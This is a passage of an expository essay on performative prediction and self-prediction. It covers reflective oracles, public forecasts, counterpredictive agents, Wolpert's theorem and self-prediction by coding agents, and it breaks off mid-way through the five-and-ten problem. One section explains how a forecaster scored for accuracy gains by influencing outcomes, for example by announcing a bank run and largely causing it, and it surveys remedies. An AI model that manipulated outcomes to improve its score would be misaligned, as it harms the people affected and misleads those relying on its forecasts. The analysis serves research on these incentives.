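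Suppose a coding agent gives a reason with every request. It starts with a 99% chance that its user approves 80% of requests at random, and a 1% chance that she approves every request that comes with a reason. The second hypothesis is true. Each approval is 1.25 times as likely under the true hypothesis, so each one multiplies the odds of that hypothesis by 1.25. The agent gives it a 52% chance after 21 approvals and a 99% chance after 40. If the agent had initially given the true hypothesis a 0% chance, no number of approvals would have changed that.

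Nachbar objected that the condition is very hard to meet in games like matching pennies. Suppose each player believes that the other shows heads with some fixed but unknown probability, independently each day. These beliefs allow every probability from 0 to 1, but a rational player who holds them almost always finds one option slightly better and plays it for certain, then switches when new evidence favors the other. So neither player uses a fixed probability, and each has ruled out the other's actual strategy from the start. A broader set of beliefs leads to more complicated best replies, which may again fall outside the set. Nachbar argues that it is difficult to find any plausible set of beliefs that includes the best replies to those beliefs.

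Computer programs that try to predict each other face a similar difficulty. If A predicts B by running B's program, and B's program runs A's, then A has to simulate B simulating A, and so on without end. Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, in *Reflective Oracles* (2015), avoid this with a hypothetical device that answers questions about programs, including programs that consult the device themselves. In matching pennies it works as follows:

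1. A's program asks whether B is more than 50% likely to show heads. It shows heads if the answer is yes and tails if it is no.
2. B's program asks the same about A and does the reverse.
3. The oracle must answer yes if the true probability is above 50% and no if it is below. If the probability is exactly 50%, it may answer at random.

If B were more than 50% likely to show heads, the oracle would tell A yes and A would show heads. The oracle would then tell B yes, and B would show tails, which contradicts the assumption. Assuming less than 50% leads to the opposite contradiction. The only consistent result is the equilibrium, in which both show heads exactly half the time because the oracle answers both questions at random.

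Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein used such oracles in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016) to answer Nachbar's objection. They constructed a set of strategies that includes everything an ordinary program could do and the best replies to beliefs about that same set. A player's beliefs can then allow for an opponent who reasons in the same way. Wyeth and colleagues (2025) developed this approach further for games whose rules the players know and for games they have to learn.

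This is compatible with Foster and Young's theorem, because the theorem allows exceptions with probability zero. The strategies in the set belong to players whose payoffs a program can compute, and a payoff drawn at random from a continuous range is almost never computable.

No ordinary computer can be a reflective oracle. A program can produce a series of answers that eventually settles on the right one, but in general it can't determine when that has happened. The method also requires both players to consult the same oracle, which a human operator can't do.

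## What happens when the person learns the prediction

A forecast can also go wrong when only one side predicts, because the other side hears it. Suppose a company's AI system announces each morning what percentage of the staff will use a shared server that day. If the forecast is high, some people put off their work to avoid the queue, and the forecast turns out too high.

The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that effects like this make accurate economic forecasts generally impossible. In 1954, Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, replied that a public forecast can still be right. According to *Performative Prediction* (2023), Grunberg and Modigliani studied prices. Simon studied elections, where a published poll may attract voters to the leading candidate or the trailing one.

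### How a public forecast can still be right

Suppose that when the system announces that a share p of the staff will use the server, the share who actually use it is 0.8 − 0.5p. If it announces 80%, 40% use the server, and if it announces 40%, 60% do. The announcement is correct only when p = 0.8 − 0.5p, which gives p = 0.8 / 1.5, or about 53.3%. This is a fixed point, a prediction that remains correct after people have reacted to it.

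The 1954 papers proved that a fixed point exists in a much wider range of cases. They used Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, but a simpler argument works for a single share. If the system announces 0%, the true share can't be lower than the announcement, and if it announces 100%, the true share can't be higher. So as the announcement rises from 0% to 100%, the true share minus the announced share goes from zero or more to zero or less. If this difference never jumps, it must equal zero for some announcement, and that announcement is correct.

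Palacio-Vera (2023) explains in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* that the proof therefore needs two conditions. The outcome must stay within limits, as a share always does. People's response must also be continuous, meaning a tiny change in the announcement never makes their behaviour jump.

Grunberg and Modigliani concluded that the main difficulty in social forecasting is making a correct private prediction, and that publishing it adds little further difficulty. Palacio-Vera objects that the forecaster must also know how far people believe the announcement. Suppose half of the staff ignore the announcement, and 80% of that half use the server regardless. The overall share using the server is then 0.8 − 0.25p, where p is the announced share, and the correct announcement is 64%. If the system still announces 53.3%, 66.7% of the staff will use the server.

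In Palacio-Vera's own model, people revise their expectations after each mistake. If enough of them act against the crowd, as drivers do when they avoid a busy road, a forecaster can make a correct public forecast without knowing how many people believe it. If nearly everyone follows the crowd, as in a bank run, a forecast can come true because people believe it, so the forecaster's main problem is getting them to believe it.

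Other critics doubt the continuity condition. *Epistemic Limits of Empirical Finance* (2023) reports that some authors, such as Henshel in 1995, consider continuous responses so unrealistic in social life that the proof rarely applies. The share of a group who do something also can't vary continuously. In a team of ten, the share who use the server is always a multiple of 10%, so a forecast of 53.3% can't be exactly right on any one day. This matters less if the forecast is of an average or a probability, which can take any value. Critics of Simon also argue that mathematics alone can't establish what is possible in society, and that the proof was unnecessary because public election forecasts had already come true.

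Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, studied a whole economy under uncertainty and found a different limit. A statistically correct public prediction may not exist, even in an otherwise well-behaved economy, unless the forecaster uses only a very narrow class of data.

Jumps are common where people use thresholds. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, notes that school counsellors often give extra attention to students whose predicted chances fall below a fixed number. To illustrate the effect of a jump, Perdomo describes an event whose true probability is one percentage point above the forecast if the forecast is 50% or less, and one point below it otherwise, so every forecast is wrong by one point.

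The forecaster can avoid this problem by choosing at random between 50% and a number just above it. Half the forecasts are a point too low and half are a point too high, so they are right on average. Perdomo proves that a forecaster can always learn such a randomised rule from data, however abruptly people react.

Such forecasts can be useless even when they are well calibrated. In this example, they have an average squared error of 0.25, the same as a forecaster with no information would get by always saying 50%. If the forecaster announced 0% instead, the event would happen only 1% of the time and the error would be 0.01. Announcing 100% would work equally well. The forecaster can therefore greatly reduce its error by changing what happens.

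### One person who does the opposite

A counterpredictive agent is a person or device that learns a prediction of its behaviour and does the opposite. Suppose a coding agent tells such a user whether it expects her to approve the deletion of a folder. She will do the opposite of what it says, so its stated prediction can't be correct, however much data it has about her.

An announced probability can still be correct after the person hears it if her response varies smoothly with the number. Suppose she approves with probability 1 − p when the agent announces a p chance of approval. The only correct announcement is then 50%. This is still true if she reacts more sharply, as long as announcements below 50% push her towards approval as strongly as those above 50% push her towards refusal.

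A forecast that stays correct after it is announced can be uninformative. Suppose a user has a 90% chance of approving when she hears no forecast, and that chance falls by one percentage point for every point the agent announces. An announced forecast p is then correct only if p = 0.9 − p, which gives 45%. The agent's private forecast of 90% was useful, but the only forecast it can truthfully announce is close to a coin toss.

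Even announcing a probability fails if she switches abruptly between approving and refusing. Suppose she approves whenever the announced chance of approval is 50% or less and refuses whenever it is higher. The agent could follow Perdomo's method and announce 50% and 50.1% equally often, which would be almost exactly right on average. But anyone who saw the announced number would know for certain whether she would approve.

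If a person always does the opposite of what an agent says she will do, the agent can still predict her privately. After telling her that she will approve, it can record that she will refuse, and this private prediction will be right every time. So the agent can make a correct definite prediction, but it can't truthfully reveal one to her before she acts. It could keep its forecast to itself until she has decided. It could also describe the pattern to her, although she could then prove the description wrong by doing what the agent announces just once.

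### The dispute over counterpredictive agents

Philosophers have argued about such agents because they seem to conflict with determinism, the view that the laws of nature and the state of the world at one time settle everything that happens later. Laplace wrote in 1814 that an intelligence that knew all the laws and everything about every particle could predict the whole future. In *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior* (1965), Michael Scriven used a counterpredictive person to argue that prediction has limits even in a deterministic world.

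In Scriven's case, the person has the same information as the predictor, so she works out the prediction without being told it and does the opposite. This led to a debate about speed, since a predictor that calculates faster might finish before she can work out its prediction.

Ismael (2019), in *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences*, avoids that debate by requiring the predictor to reveal its answer. Her example is a box with two lights, which flashes red when it receives the prediction "green" and green when it receives "red". A faster predictor would still fail, because the box always acts after receiving the prediction. Complete knowledge of the past should make a correct prediction possible, yet the box makes any prediction it receives false. A simple deterministic program could control the box, so the puzzle doesn't depend on free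 will.

One answer is that determinism guarantees predictability only from outside the world. An outside observer could work out that the predictor will say "green" and that the box will then flash red. The box can't react to this conclusion, because the observer's reasoning happens outside the box's world. The predictor inside may reach the same conclusion, but if it announces "red", the box flashes green. On this account, the available information does determine what the person will do, contrary to what Scriven inferred, but the predictor can't announce the result without changing it.

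Ismael answers that no predictor inside the world can have complete knowledge. To be certain what the box will do, the predictor must know all the relevant facts and also know that there are no others. However many facts it collects, there could always be another object whose influence would change the outcome. Relativity strengthens the argument because nothing travels faster than light, so some influences that will reach the box before it acts can't yet have reached the predictor.

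Her critics reply that the predictor could guess the complete state of the world. If it guessed correctly and calculated without error, it would announce what the box was going to do, which the box makes impossible. So the guess must always be wrong, and a lack of information doesn't explain why. Some philosophers take this as support for Humeanism about laws of nature, the view that the laws summarise what happens rather than make it happen. On this view, the laws depend on the whole history of the world, including what the box does.

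Others see the puzzle as one of logic. Alan Turing proved that no program can correctly determine whether any given program will ever stop. If one could, it could be used to build a program that does the opposite of what is predicted for it. Gijsbers (2021) argues that the parallel with Turing's proof helps to solve the puzzle. Garrett and Joaquin (2021) argue that the impossibility needs no explanation, and that mathematicians didn't ask for one for Turing's result.

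A developer doesn't need to settle this dispute, because all sides accept that a prediction fails if the person hears it and reliably defies it. How often real users behave like the box is an empirical question, and most people probably defy some predictions and go along with others. The same problem limits what a system can predict about itself.

### Retraining on people's reactions

Most developers train a system on past behaviour, deploy it, and retrain it on what people do next, rather than calculating a fixed point. In 2020, Perdomo, Zrnic, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt introduced a framework for this called performative prediction, in which the data depend on the deployed model. A model is performatively stable if no other model would better fit the data that result from its deployment. It is performatively optimal if no other model would have a lower error when each model is tested on the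 data that result from its own deployment.

In the simplest case, the model is a single forecast p, and f(p) is the share of people who act after hearing it. Each round of retraining replaces the forecast with the share that the last one produced:

next forecast = f(last forecast)

If people respond weakly enough to the forecast, repeatedly revising it to match their behaviour leads to a single fixed point, wherever it starts. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) states the condition for a unique fixed point, which is that f, the function from forecast to behaviour, has a Lipschitz constant below 1. This means that a one-point change in the forecast changes behaviour by at most a fixed amount that is less than one point.

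The table compares two groups of staff. In the first, the share who use the server is again 0.8 − 0.5p, so a one-point rise in the forecast lowers the share by half a point. In the second, the share is 1.1 − 1.2p, kept between 0 and 1, so the same rise lowers it by 1.2 points.

| Forecast number | Weak response | Strong response |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.0% | 60.0% |
| 2 | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| 3 | 55.0% | 64.4% |
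| 4 | 52.5% | 32.7% |
| 5 | 53.8% | 70.7% |
| 6 | 53.1% | 25.1% |
| 10 | 53.3% | 0% |
| 11 | 53.3% | 100% |

With the weak response, each retraining halves the forecast's distance from the fixed point. With the strong response, each retraining increases that distance by a fifth, until the forecasts alternate between 0% and 100% indefinitely. A correct forecast of 50% exists in the second case too, but retraining moves the forecasts away from it.

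Smaller steps can help the forecast settle. If each round moves it only halfway towards the latest result, the strong case goes from 60% to 49% and then to 50.1%. For richer models, early proofs that retraining settles also required the response to the forecast to be weak and smooth enough, so they don't apply to the thresholds that school counsellors use. Perdomo's randomised method removes this requirement for yes/no outcomes when the forecast affects only the outcome and not the data it is based on.

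### Why rewarding accuracy can reward influence

A stable forecast, one that is still correct after the person hears it, may not get the best score. Suppose a user becomes more willing to approve a request when she hears that the agent expects her to. If the agent announces probability p of approval, she approves with probability 0.3 + 0.5p. The only correct forecast is 60%, which has an expected Brier penalty of 0.24. If the agent announces 100% instead, the forecast is false, but she approves 80% of the time, and because she is now more predictable the expected penalty falls to 0.20.

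Oesterheld and colleagues prove that proper scoring rules, such as the Brier score, don't guarantee honest forecasts when the forecast can influence the outcome. For every strictly proper scoring rule, there are cases with exactly one fixed point where a different forecast scores better than the fixed point. Under fairly mild assumptions about how people respond, the best-scoring forecast is almost never correct, excluding forecasts that give some outcome a probability of 0% or 100%.

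They also simulated 948 cases with five possible outcomes. On average, the best-scoring forecast was a straight-line distance of 0.10 from the true probabilities. Overstating one outcome by 7 percentage points and understating another by 7 gives about that distance. The simulated cases assumed a linear response, so they don't show how large the errors would be with real people.

With several fixed points, a system can also gain by choosing between them. In an example by Oesterheld and colleagues, a newspaper's AI forecasts whether customers will rush to withdraw their money from a bank, and readers react to the forecast. The true probability of a bank run after a forecast of p is

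f(p) = p − 1.5 × (p − 0.1) × (p − 0.6) × (p − 0.9)

Forecasts of a 10%, 60% or 90% chance that the bank will fail are all correct, because each matches the probability of failure once readers have seen it. The expected Brier penalty for a correct forecast is p(1 − p), which is 0.24 at 60% and 0.09 at 10% or 90%. A system that reports only correct forecasts and minimizes its expected penalty would therefore avoid 60%, where readers are hardest to predict. Forecasts of 10% and 90% have the same expected penalty, although the bank is probably safe after the first and will probably fail after the second.

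A system free to report any probability would do worse for the bank. If it announces a 100% chance of a run, the run happens with probability 94.6% and the expected penalty is 0.054, lower than for any other announcement. A system designed only to minimize its Brier penalty would therefore announce a 100% chance of a run and largely cause it, even though a forecast of 10% would have been correct.

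All of this can happen with a system that has no goal beyond its score, but training must give the system credit for the effects of its forecasts, and the system must discover those effects.

### Proposed remedies

Oesterheld and colleagues recommend training methods that don't reward a forecast for influencing the outcome. The developer observes the outcomes that a forecast produced, then treats them as fixed while adjusting the forecast to match them. In the approval example, this moves the forecast from 100% to 80%, then 70%, then 65%, and eventually to the correct 60%.

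When there are several fixed points, the starting forecast determines which one retraining reaches. In the bank example, retraining moves a forecast of 50% down to 10% and a forecast of 70% up to 90%. The system no longer has an incentive to favor a bank run, but its forecast can still cause one.

Another remedy is to change the scoring rule. For yes/no outcomes, Oesterheld and colleagues found rules that keep the best-scoring forecast as close to the truth as the developer wants, given a limit on how strongly people respond to it. But these rules make accuracy exponentially more important at some probabilities than at others, so a system trained with them might forecast badly at the probabilities where accuracy matters little to its score. With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can bring the best-scoring forecast arbitrarily close to the truth. *Scoring Rules for Performative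 Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) also constructs a simple class of rules that discourages manipulation, but in a particular model with two outcomes.

In *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025) propose scoring the gap between the forecast and the true probability. A correct forecast then has zero penalty whether it is 60% or 10%, so the system gains nothing by making people predictable. Nobody observes the true probability, but if a developer can observe two independent outcomes, y₁ and y₂ (each 1 or 0), after the same forecast p, the product (p − y₁)(p − y₂) equals the squared gap on average. This might be practical for routine approvals, but a bank run can't be repeated to get a second outcome.

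They also show that a conditional forecast can be correct when an ordinary one can't. In their simplified Covid example, officials impose social distancing if the forecast chance of many cases is above 50%, and distancing then prevents those cases. Any ordinary forecast is therefore wrong, but the forecaster can correctly say that there will be many cases without distancing and few with it. This works because the forecast affects the outcome only through the officials' decision.

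Conditional forecasts create a new incentive problem because they can influence which condition comes about. Suppose a manager chooses the project with the higher forecast chance of success, and the true chances are 60% for project A and 10% for project B. Honest forecasts lead the manager to choose A, with an expected Brier penalty of 0.24. If the forecaster gives A only 5% but reports B honestly, the manager chooses B and the expected penalty falls to 0.09. The manager never tries A, so the lie isn't discovered. Boeken and colleagues show that combining a reward for the manager's own success with a proper score can solve this, if the conditions capture all of the forecast's influence.

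Armstrong and O'Rorke (2017) avoid the problem in another way, by asking an AI that only answers questions to predict a situation its forecast can't affect. The server system, for example, could forecast how many people would come if it announced nothing. This removes the incentive to influence people, but the forecast may be wrong on a day when the staff do hear it.

### A prediction that nobody reveals

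People may also change their behaviour because they believe a system has predicted it, even if they never hear the prediction. In Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick discussed in 1969, a predictor has already decided what to put in a box, based on its prediction of whether a person will take only that box or a second one as well. *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (Naito and Shirado, 2026) reports four online experiments based on this problem, with 1,305 people.

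Box A always held $1. Box B held $3 if the AI had predicted that the participant would take only Box B, and nothing if it had predicted that they would take both. Participants knew these rules and knew that their choice could no longer change the contents, but they didn't know what the AI had predicted. Taking both boxes paid $1 more than taking only Box B, whatever Box B held.

Someone can still have a reason to leave Box A. If the AI predicts well, people who take only Box B will usually find $3 in it, and people who take both boxes will usually find Box B empty. Philosophers call this evidential reasoning, because the person treats their own choice as evidence about what the AI did. Someone who reasons causally considers only what the choice can change, and so favours taking both boxes.

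In the first two experiments, other participants faced the same boxes but learned that a random device had determined the contents.

| Experiment | What determined Box B, according to the instructions | Took only Box B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Random wheel | 26.0% |
| 1 | AI prediction | 41.0% |
| 2 | Random generator | 15.3% |
| 2 | AI prediction | 45.0% |
| 2 | AI prediction after a chat with the AI | 42.0% |

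Using combined data from the 801 people in these experiments, Naito and Shirado estimate that the AI multiplied the odds of giving up the sure dollar by 3.39. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so the share of people who gave up the dollar rose by less, from about 18% to 43%. The chat made no detectable difference, although the researchers had instructed the chatbot to end it by telling people it knew what they would do.

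Naito and Shirado say that over 40% of participants treated the AI as a predictive authority. That figure is the share who took only Box B, and it probably overstates the AI's effect, since many people made the same choice with a random device. Some participants also said they had tried to do the opposite of what the AI predicted. If they thought it had predicted they would take both boxes, they should also have expected Box B to be empty.

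Participants' beliefs about the AI's accuracy don't fully explain their choices either. If the AI's accuracy is a, then under evidential reasoning Box B alone is worth 3a dollars and both boxes are worth 1 + 3(1 − a), so taking Box B alone is better only if a is above two thirds. On average, participants in the second experiment thought the AI would be right about 62% of the time, and those who took one box had similar beliefs to those who took both. Naito and Shirado suggest that people also differ in how closely they connect their actual choice with the one they expected to make. The researchers estimated this connection from a model of the choices and did not measure it directly.

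About 43% of people gave up $1 by taking only Box B, an average loss of 43 cents per person. Earnings were therefore lower than if everyone had taken both boxes, by 10.7% of the $4 available if the AI always predicts one box, or 42.9% of the $1 available if it always predicts two. The average loss was about 25 cents more than among people who faced a random device. The AI never actually predicted anyone's choice, so these results show the effect of believing in a predictor. With a predictor that was right 90% of the time, people who took only Box B would earn $2.70 on average, compared with $1.30 for people who took both.

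The third experiment used imaginary situations. In one, a company had already predicted whether a candidate would interview elsewhere and used that prediction to decide whether to offer them a job. Across three such situations, 10.6% of people gave up the extra option when nobody had made a prediction, compared with 26.7% when an AI had and 36.6% when a human expert had, so the effect is not specific to AI.

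In the last experiment, 201 people played five rounds and saw the result after each. For half of them, the AI always predicted that they would take only Box B, and for the others, that they would take both boxes. The share taking only Box B stayed about the same in the first group and fell in the second, where Box B was always empty. People in the second group may have learned that it was empty without coming to believe the AI could predict them. But 30.6% of that group still took only Box B in the final round.

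Across both groups, the AI's accuracy rose from 50.7% to 59.2% over the five rounds. The AI made the same prediction every time, so the accuracy rose because the users changed. A developer who looked only at the accuracy figures might wrongly conclude that the system was learning to predict its users.

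## Why a system cannot fully predict itself

A user may also want the agent to predict its own behaviour. Before leaving a coding agent to work overnight, she might ask whether it will delete anything without checking with her. To answer correctly, the agent needs self-prediction, a system's forecast of its own later output or action.

A program can contain and use a complete description of itself without needing an endless series of copies, each inside the last. The limits on self-prediction come instead from contradiction, time and chance.

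### A program can contain its own description

The following two lines show how to avoid the endless copying:

Print the following sentence twice, the second time in quotation marks.

"Print the following sentence twice, the second time in quotation marks."

Anyone who follows the instruction in the first line will print both lines exactly. The instruction uses the quoted sentence twice, so no third copy is necessary. Programmers use the same method to write quines, which are programs that print their own text.

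In 1938, the mathematician Stephen Kleene proved a much more general result, the second recursion theorem. As *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) states it, for every computable rule f that turns one program into another, there is a program e that behaves exactly like f(e). If f turns any program into one that prints the original program's text, then e prints its own text. If f instead produces a program that counts the characters in the original, e counts its own characters.

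According to *A Swiss Pocket Knife for Computability* (2013), Kleene's proof essentially constructs a self-reproducing program. *Fixed-point tile sets and their applications* (2009) concludes that a programmer may write a program as if the program already had access to its own full text. A coding agent could therefore have its complete source code and reason about it, but working out what that code will do is a separate problem.

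### When the forecast changes the action

Suppose a coding agent plans to delete a folder, and a safeguard makes it forecast before each step whether it will do so. If it forecasts that it will, it asks the user instead. If it forecasts that it won't, it follows its plan and deletes the folder. Either forecast would be wrong, so the agent is counterpredictive towards itself.

As with forecasts about people, the developer can fix this by asking about a situation the forecast can't affect. Here, that means asking what the agent would do with the safeguard off.

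Askell (2019), in *Does deliberation limit prediction?*, discusses Bob, a counterpredictive person who sees the forecast of a machine that is otherwise 99% accurate. The puzzle combines three assumptions:

- One process correctly predicts every process.
- Another process, when it receives a prediction of its behaviour, always does something else.
- The second process can use the first as a part of itself.

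These assumptions can't all be true. For computer programs, the usual response is to give up the first, as in Turing's proof about whether programs stop. Askell notes that Bob could also be his own prediction machine, which would make the second assumption easier to doubt. If Bob can't help forming a correct forecast after he decides but before he acts, he can never rebel against it.

Some agents have the opposite problem. If an agent deletes a folder exactly when it forecasts that it will, it will be correct whether it forecasts "yes" or "no". Its source code alone then doesn't determine what it will do, because something else has to determine which forecast it makes.

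### Wolpert's theorem

A predictor can fail even if no one tries to defy its predictions. In *Physical limits of inference* (2007), the physicist and computer scientist David Wolpert showed that no device can reliably predict everything about a universe that contains it. He gave a simpler version in *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge* (2017).

Wolpert starts with the set of all possible histories of a universe. In each history, an inference device has a setup, such as the question and data it receives, and a yes-or-no conclusion. The device infers a quantity, such as tomorrow's weather, if for each possible value some setup guarantees a correct answer to "Will it have this value?" This definition is broad enough to include devices that are right by accident.

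In the proof, the device must answer a question about its own conclusion: "Will your answer to this question be no?" Answering yes is wrong because the device didn't answer no, and answering no is wrong because it did. In Wolpert's notation, the conclusion Y is 1 for yes and −1 for no. A correct answer would require Y = −Y, which neither value satisfies.

The proof assumes only that the device is part of the universe and can give both answers. It doesn't depend on particular laws of physics, and it holds even if the universe is finite and free of chaos, the device has unlimited computing power, or the device answers after the event. Adding a second device to handle the question the first can't answer doesn't help, because the two together form a larger device with its own unanswerable question.

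A second theorem shows that two devices can't both infer each other if each can have any setup regardless of the other's. Suppose someone asks Bob whether Alice's answer will be yes, and asks Alice whether Bob's answer will be no. Bob is right only if their answers are the same, and Alice is right only if they are different, so at least one of them must be wrong.

This second result is much weaker if the devices only have to be right with high probability. Wolpert constructs a case in which both are almost always right. A stricter limit applies if each device has two equally likely setups and the two devices' setups are statistically independent. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than a coin toss, the product of the two accuracies can't exceed 1/4. Both devices could therefore score 0.5 by being right about 75% of the time.

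In Scientific American's *Within Any Possible Universe, No Intellect Can Ever Know It All*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson says the basic limit always seemed fairly obvious to him, but he finds it useful to spell out the assumptions. The theorem guarantees only that each device fails on some question, which another device may be able to answer. It doesn't stop a coding agent from correctly telling its user whether it will delete a folder tonight, if the answer doesn't change what the agent does.

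### Why running a copy is too slow

The most direct way to predict what a program will do is to run a copy of it. But if an agent takes ten minutes to decide whether to delete a folder, a copy on the same hardware also takes ten minutes, so the forecast arrives no earlier than the decision.

A faster computer could work out a system's choice before the system does, but then one system is predicting another. *Self-reference and the acyclicity of rational choice* (Gaifman, 1999) gives the example of a friend who knows someone's preferences and calculates faster than he does, so she can tell him what he will choose before he has worked it out.

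If a system predicts its own decision by simulating itself, and making the forecast is part of that decision, each simulated copy must run another copy and the simulation never finishes. The same happens when two programs simulate each other. *Do we live in a [quantum] simulation?* (2022) makes this argument about a computer that simulates the universe it is in.

Memory imposes a similar limit. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) points out that a model of an agent in every detail would have to be as big as the agent. This is compatible with the recursion theorem, because running a short program can take far more memory than storing its text.

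A system can predict itself early if its behaviour is simpler than the computation that produces it. For example, a program that adds the numbers from 1 to 1,000,000 one at a time could first predict the total, 500,000,500,000, in a single step with the formula n(n + 1)/2. Similarly, an agent with a fixed rule to ask before every deletion can say at the start that it will ask, even if it then spends an hour examining files.

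No forecasting program can predict the output of every program in half the time that program takes to run. Suppose one could predict the yes/no output of any ten-minute program in five minutes. Someone could then write a ten-minute program that spends its first five minutes running the forecasting program on itself and then gives the opposite answer. The recursion theorem allows a program to use its own text in this way. The forecast would be wrong, so no such forecasting program can exist.

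### Systems that choose at random

Language models usually choose words by sampling, which means drawing at random from options with different probabilities. Suppose an agent has a 60% chance of answering "delete" and a 40% chance of answering "ask". If nobody can know the result of the draw in advance, the best forecast is "delete" every time, which will be right 60% of the time. The same method works best for a person whose answers vary. The agent can't predict its own answer any better than an outside observer who knows the same probabilities.

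The agent could be right more often by remembering its forecast and acting to match it, but then its choice would no longer be an independent 60/40 draw. Computers often produce "random" numbers from a starting value called a seed. A forecaster that knows the seed and the procedure can reproduce the draw, so the remaining difficulties are time and contradiction.

Exact wording is especially hard to predict. If the most likely word has a 60% chance at each of 20 steps, the chance of getting the most likely word every time is 0.6²⁰, or about 1 in 27,000. The meaning can be much easier to predict, because a system can ask the user for permission in many different ways.

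An agent that chooses partly at random can still forecast its choices accurately as probabilities. If it has a 60% chance of choosing "delete", it can report 60%, and over many similar cases its reports will be well calibrated. Randomness can even resolve a contradiction, which hypothetical reflective oracles do by answering at random.

### Can someone predict a choice while making it?

Some philosophers hold that deliberation crowds out prediction, meaning that a person deciding what to do can't predict her choice, or has no use for such a prediction. Rabinowicz, in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?*, distinguishes two versions of this claim. On the weak version, the person deciding doesn't give any of her options a probability of exactly 0 or 1. On the strong version, which Wolfgang Spohn and Isaac Levi defend, she gives them no probabilities at all. Most defenders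 apply the claim only to her present choice, so she may still predict her later ones.

The main argument uses bets. A common way to measure someone's probability for an event is to find the price at which she would be equally willing to buy or sell a bet on it. If that price is $90 for a bet that pays $200, her betting rate is 90/200, so her probability is 0.45.

According to Rabinowicz's reconstruction of Spohn's argument, this method fails for her own actions. Suppose a trip by train is worth $10 to her and the same trip by bus is worth $12. Someone offers her bets that she will take the train.

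| Price | Payout | Betting rate | Net gain if she takes the train | Train plus bet | Her choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | $4 | 0.25 | $3 | $13 | Buys the bet, takes the train |
| $97 | $100 | 0.97 | $3 | $13 | Buys the bet, takes the train |
| $9 | $10 | 0.90 | $1 | $11 | Refuses the bet, takes the bus |

Someone who accepts a betting rate of 0.97 on an event outside her control should also accept 0.90. But here she refuses the lower rate because the gain is too small to make taking the train worthwhile, so no betting rate represents her probability of taking it.

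Levi (2007), in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, gives a different version of the argument. Suppose a woman choosing between a bus and a train prefers the bus, and someone offers her a bet that pays $100 if she takes it. She should be willing to pay up to $100 for the bet, because she can buy it and then take the bus. Her betting rate is therefore 1, and if that rate measures her probability, she is certain to take the bus. But if she is certain not to take the train, it isn't a real option, and she has nothing left to decide. Levi says that probabilities for her options would be useless for deliberation, because she couldn't use them to value bets as she uses other probabilities, but he doesn't claim they would be incoherent.

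Rabinowicz objects that being willing to buy the bet and take the bus together doesn't imply being willing to buy the bet on its own. If she has any doubt that she will take the bus, she shouldn't pay $100 for a bet that can at most return her money. Levi answers that she controls both actions and can choose them as a package, so she has no reason for doubt. If she lacks that control, she is predicting her behaviour instead of deliberating about it. Rabinowicz also suggests that she may have probabilities that don't show up in her bets.

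James Joyce, whose reply Askell quotes, accepts that "I will probably do this, so I should" is always bad reasoning. But he sees no need to ban people from assigning probabilities to their own actions, because the standard calculation of an action's value doesn't use them. It uses the probability of each outcome given the action, such as the chance of arriving late if you take the bus. Askell objects that someone like Bob may enjoy defying predictions, and it seems reasonable for him to consider his own forecast when deciding.

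Hájek, in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, rejects the main arguments for the claim, including those from betting, and proposes several uses for probabilities of one's own options. In Vavova's summary, he argues that the claim conflicts with mainstream epistemology and decision theory and has absurd consequences. One odd consequence is that a person suddenly stops having a probability for what she will do when she begins to deliberate, even though she still has the evidence she had before, such as good evidence from yesterday that she would take the bus today.

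Liu and Price reply that familiar situations contain similar gaps. They also argue that an agent shouldn't be expected to know more than observers do about her own mental states. *Prediction and Decision* (2026) explains that a decision does give her a view of her future, but one based on her reasons for acting rather than on evidence of what is likely. *Self Prediction in Practical Reasoning* (2020) takes the middle position that the arguments restrict the use of self-prediction in deliberation but don't justify a complete ban.

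Rabinowicz mentions a way to weaken the claim. One part of the mind could hold the prediction while the part that chooses has no access to it. This would suit an AI system well, because a developer could build a coding agent with a separate process that forecasts deletions for the user but sends nothing back to the process that decides on them.

### A rule against circular reasons

Gaifman proposes that a person's reasons for choosing an option may refer to the option, but not to the fact that she is choosing it. He calls this principle acyclicity and makes an exception for choices meant to send a message to someone else, such as meeting a friend at the airport to show affection.

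In one of his examples, Eve is deciding whether to lend Clive $1,000. The outcome is worth 13 to her if he repays with the promised interest, 7 if he repays without it and −16 if he doesn't repay. Cassandra, who is known for successful predictions, warns Eve not to lend the money but predicts that she will anyway.

| Source of the estimate | Repays with interest | Repays without interest | Doesn't repay |
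|---|---|---|---|
| Eve | 70% | 20% | 10% |
| Cassandra | 20% | 30% | 50% |

Eve gives Cassandra's estimates 80% of the weight. The expected value of lending is then −0.86, so Eve should refuse. But if she refuses, Cassandra's second prediction is wrong, and the weight on her estimates falls to, say, 70%. The expected value of lending becomes 0.36, so Eve should lend. If she lends, the prediction comes true, the weight rises above 80%, and refusing looks better again.

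Gaifman's rule breaks the circle by excluding the second prediction from Eve's reasons. She may still use Cassandra's past record and Cassandra's warning about Clive, so she refuses the loan. After she has decided, the failed prediction can count against Cassandra in later cases. The rule also implies that people shouldn't estimate how likely they are to choose an option while they are choosing, which is close to Spohn and Levi's claim.

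According to Gaifman, deciding by coin toss is different. Someone who lets a coin decide has already made her choice, which was to follow the coin, so a prediction of the result is about the coin rather than about her choice.

### The five-and-ten problem

A program that reasons about its own source code has no automatic protection against such circles. Demski and Garrabrant illustrate this with an agent that can take either $5 or $10 and wants as much money as possible. Its program works as follows:

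1. Search for a proof of a statement of the form "If I take the $5, I get x, and if I take the $10, I get y."
2. If the search finds such a proof with x greater than y, take the $5.
3. Otherwise, take the $10.

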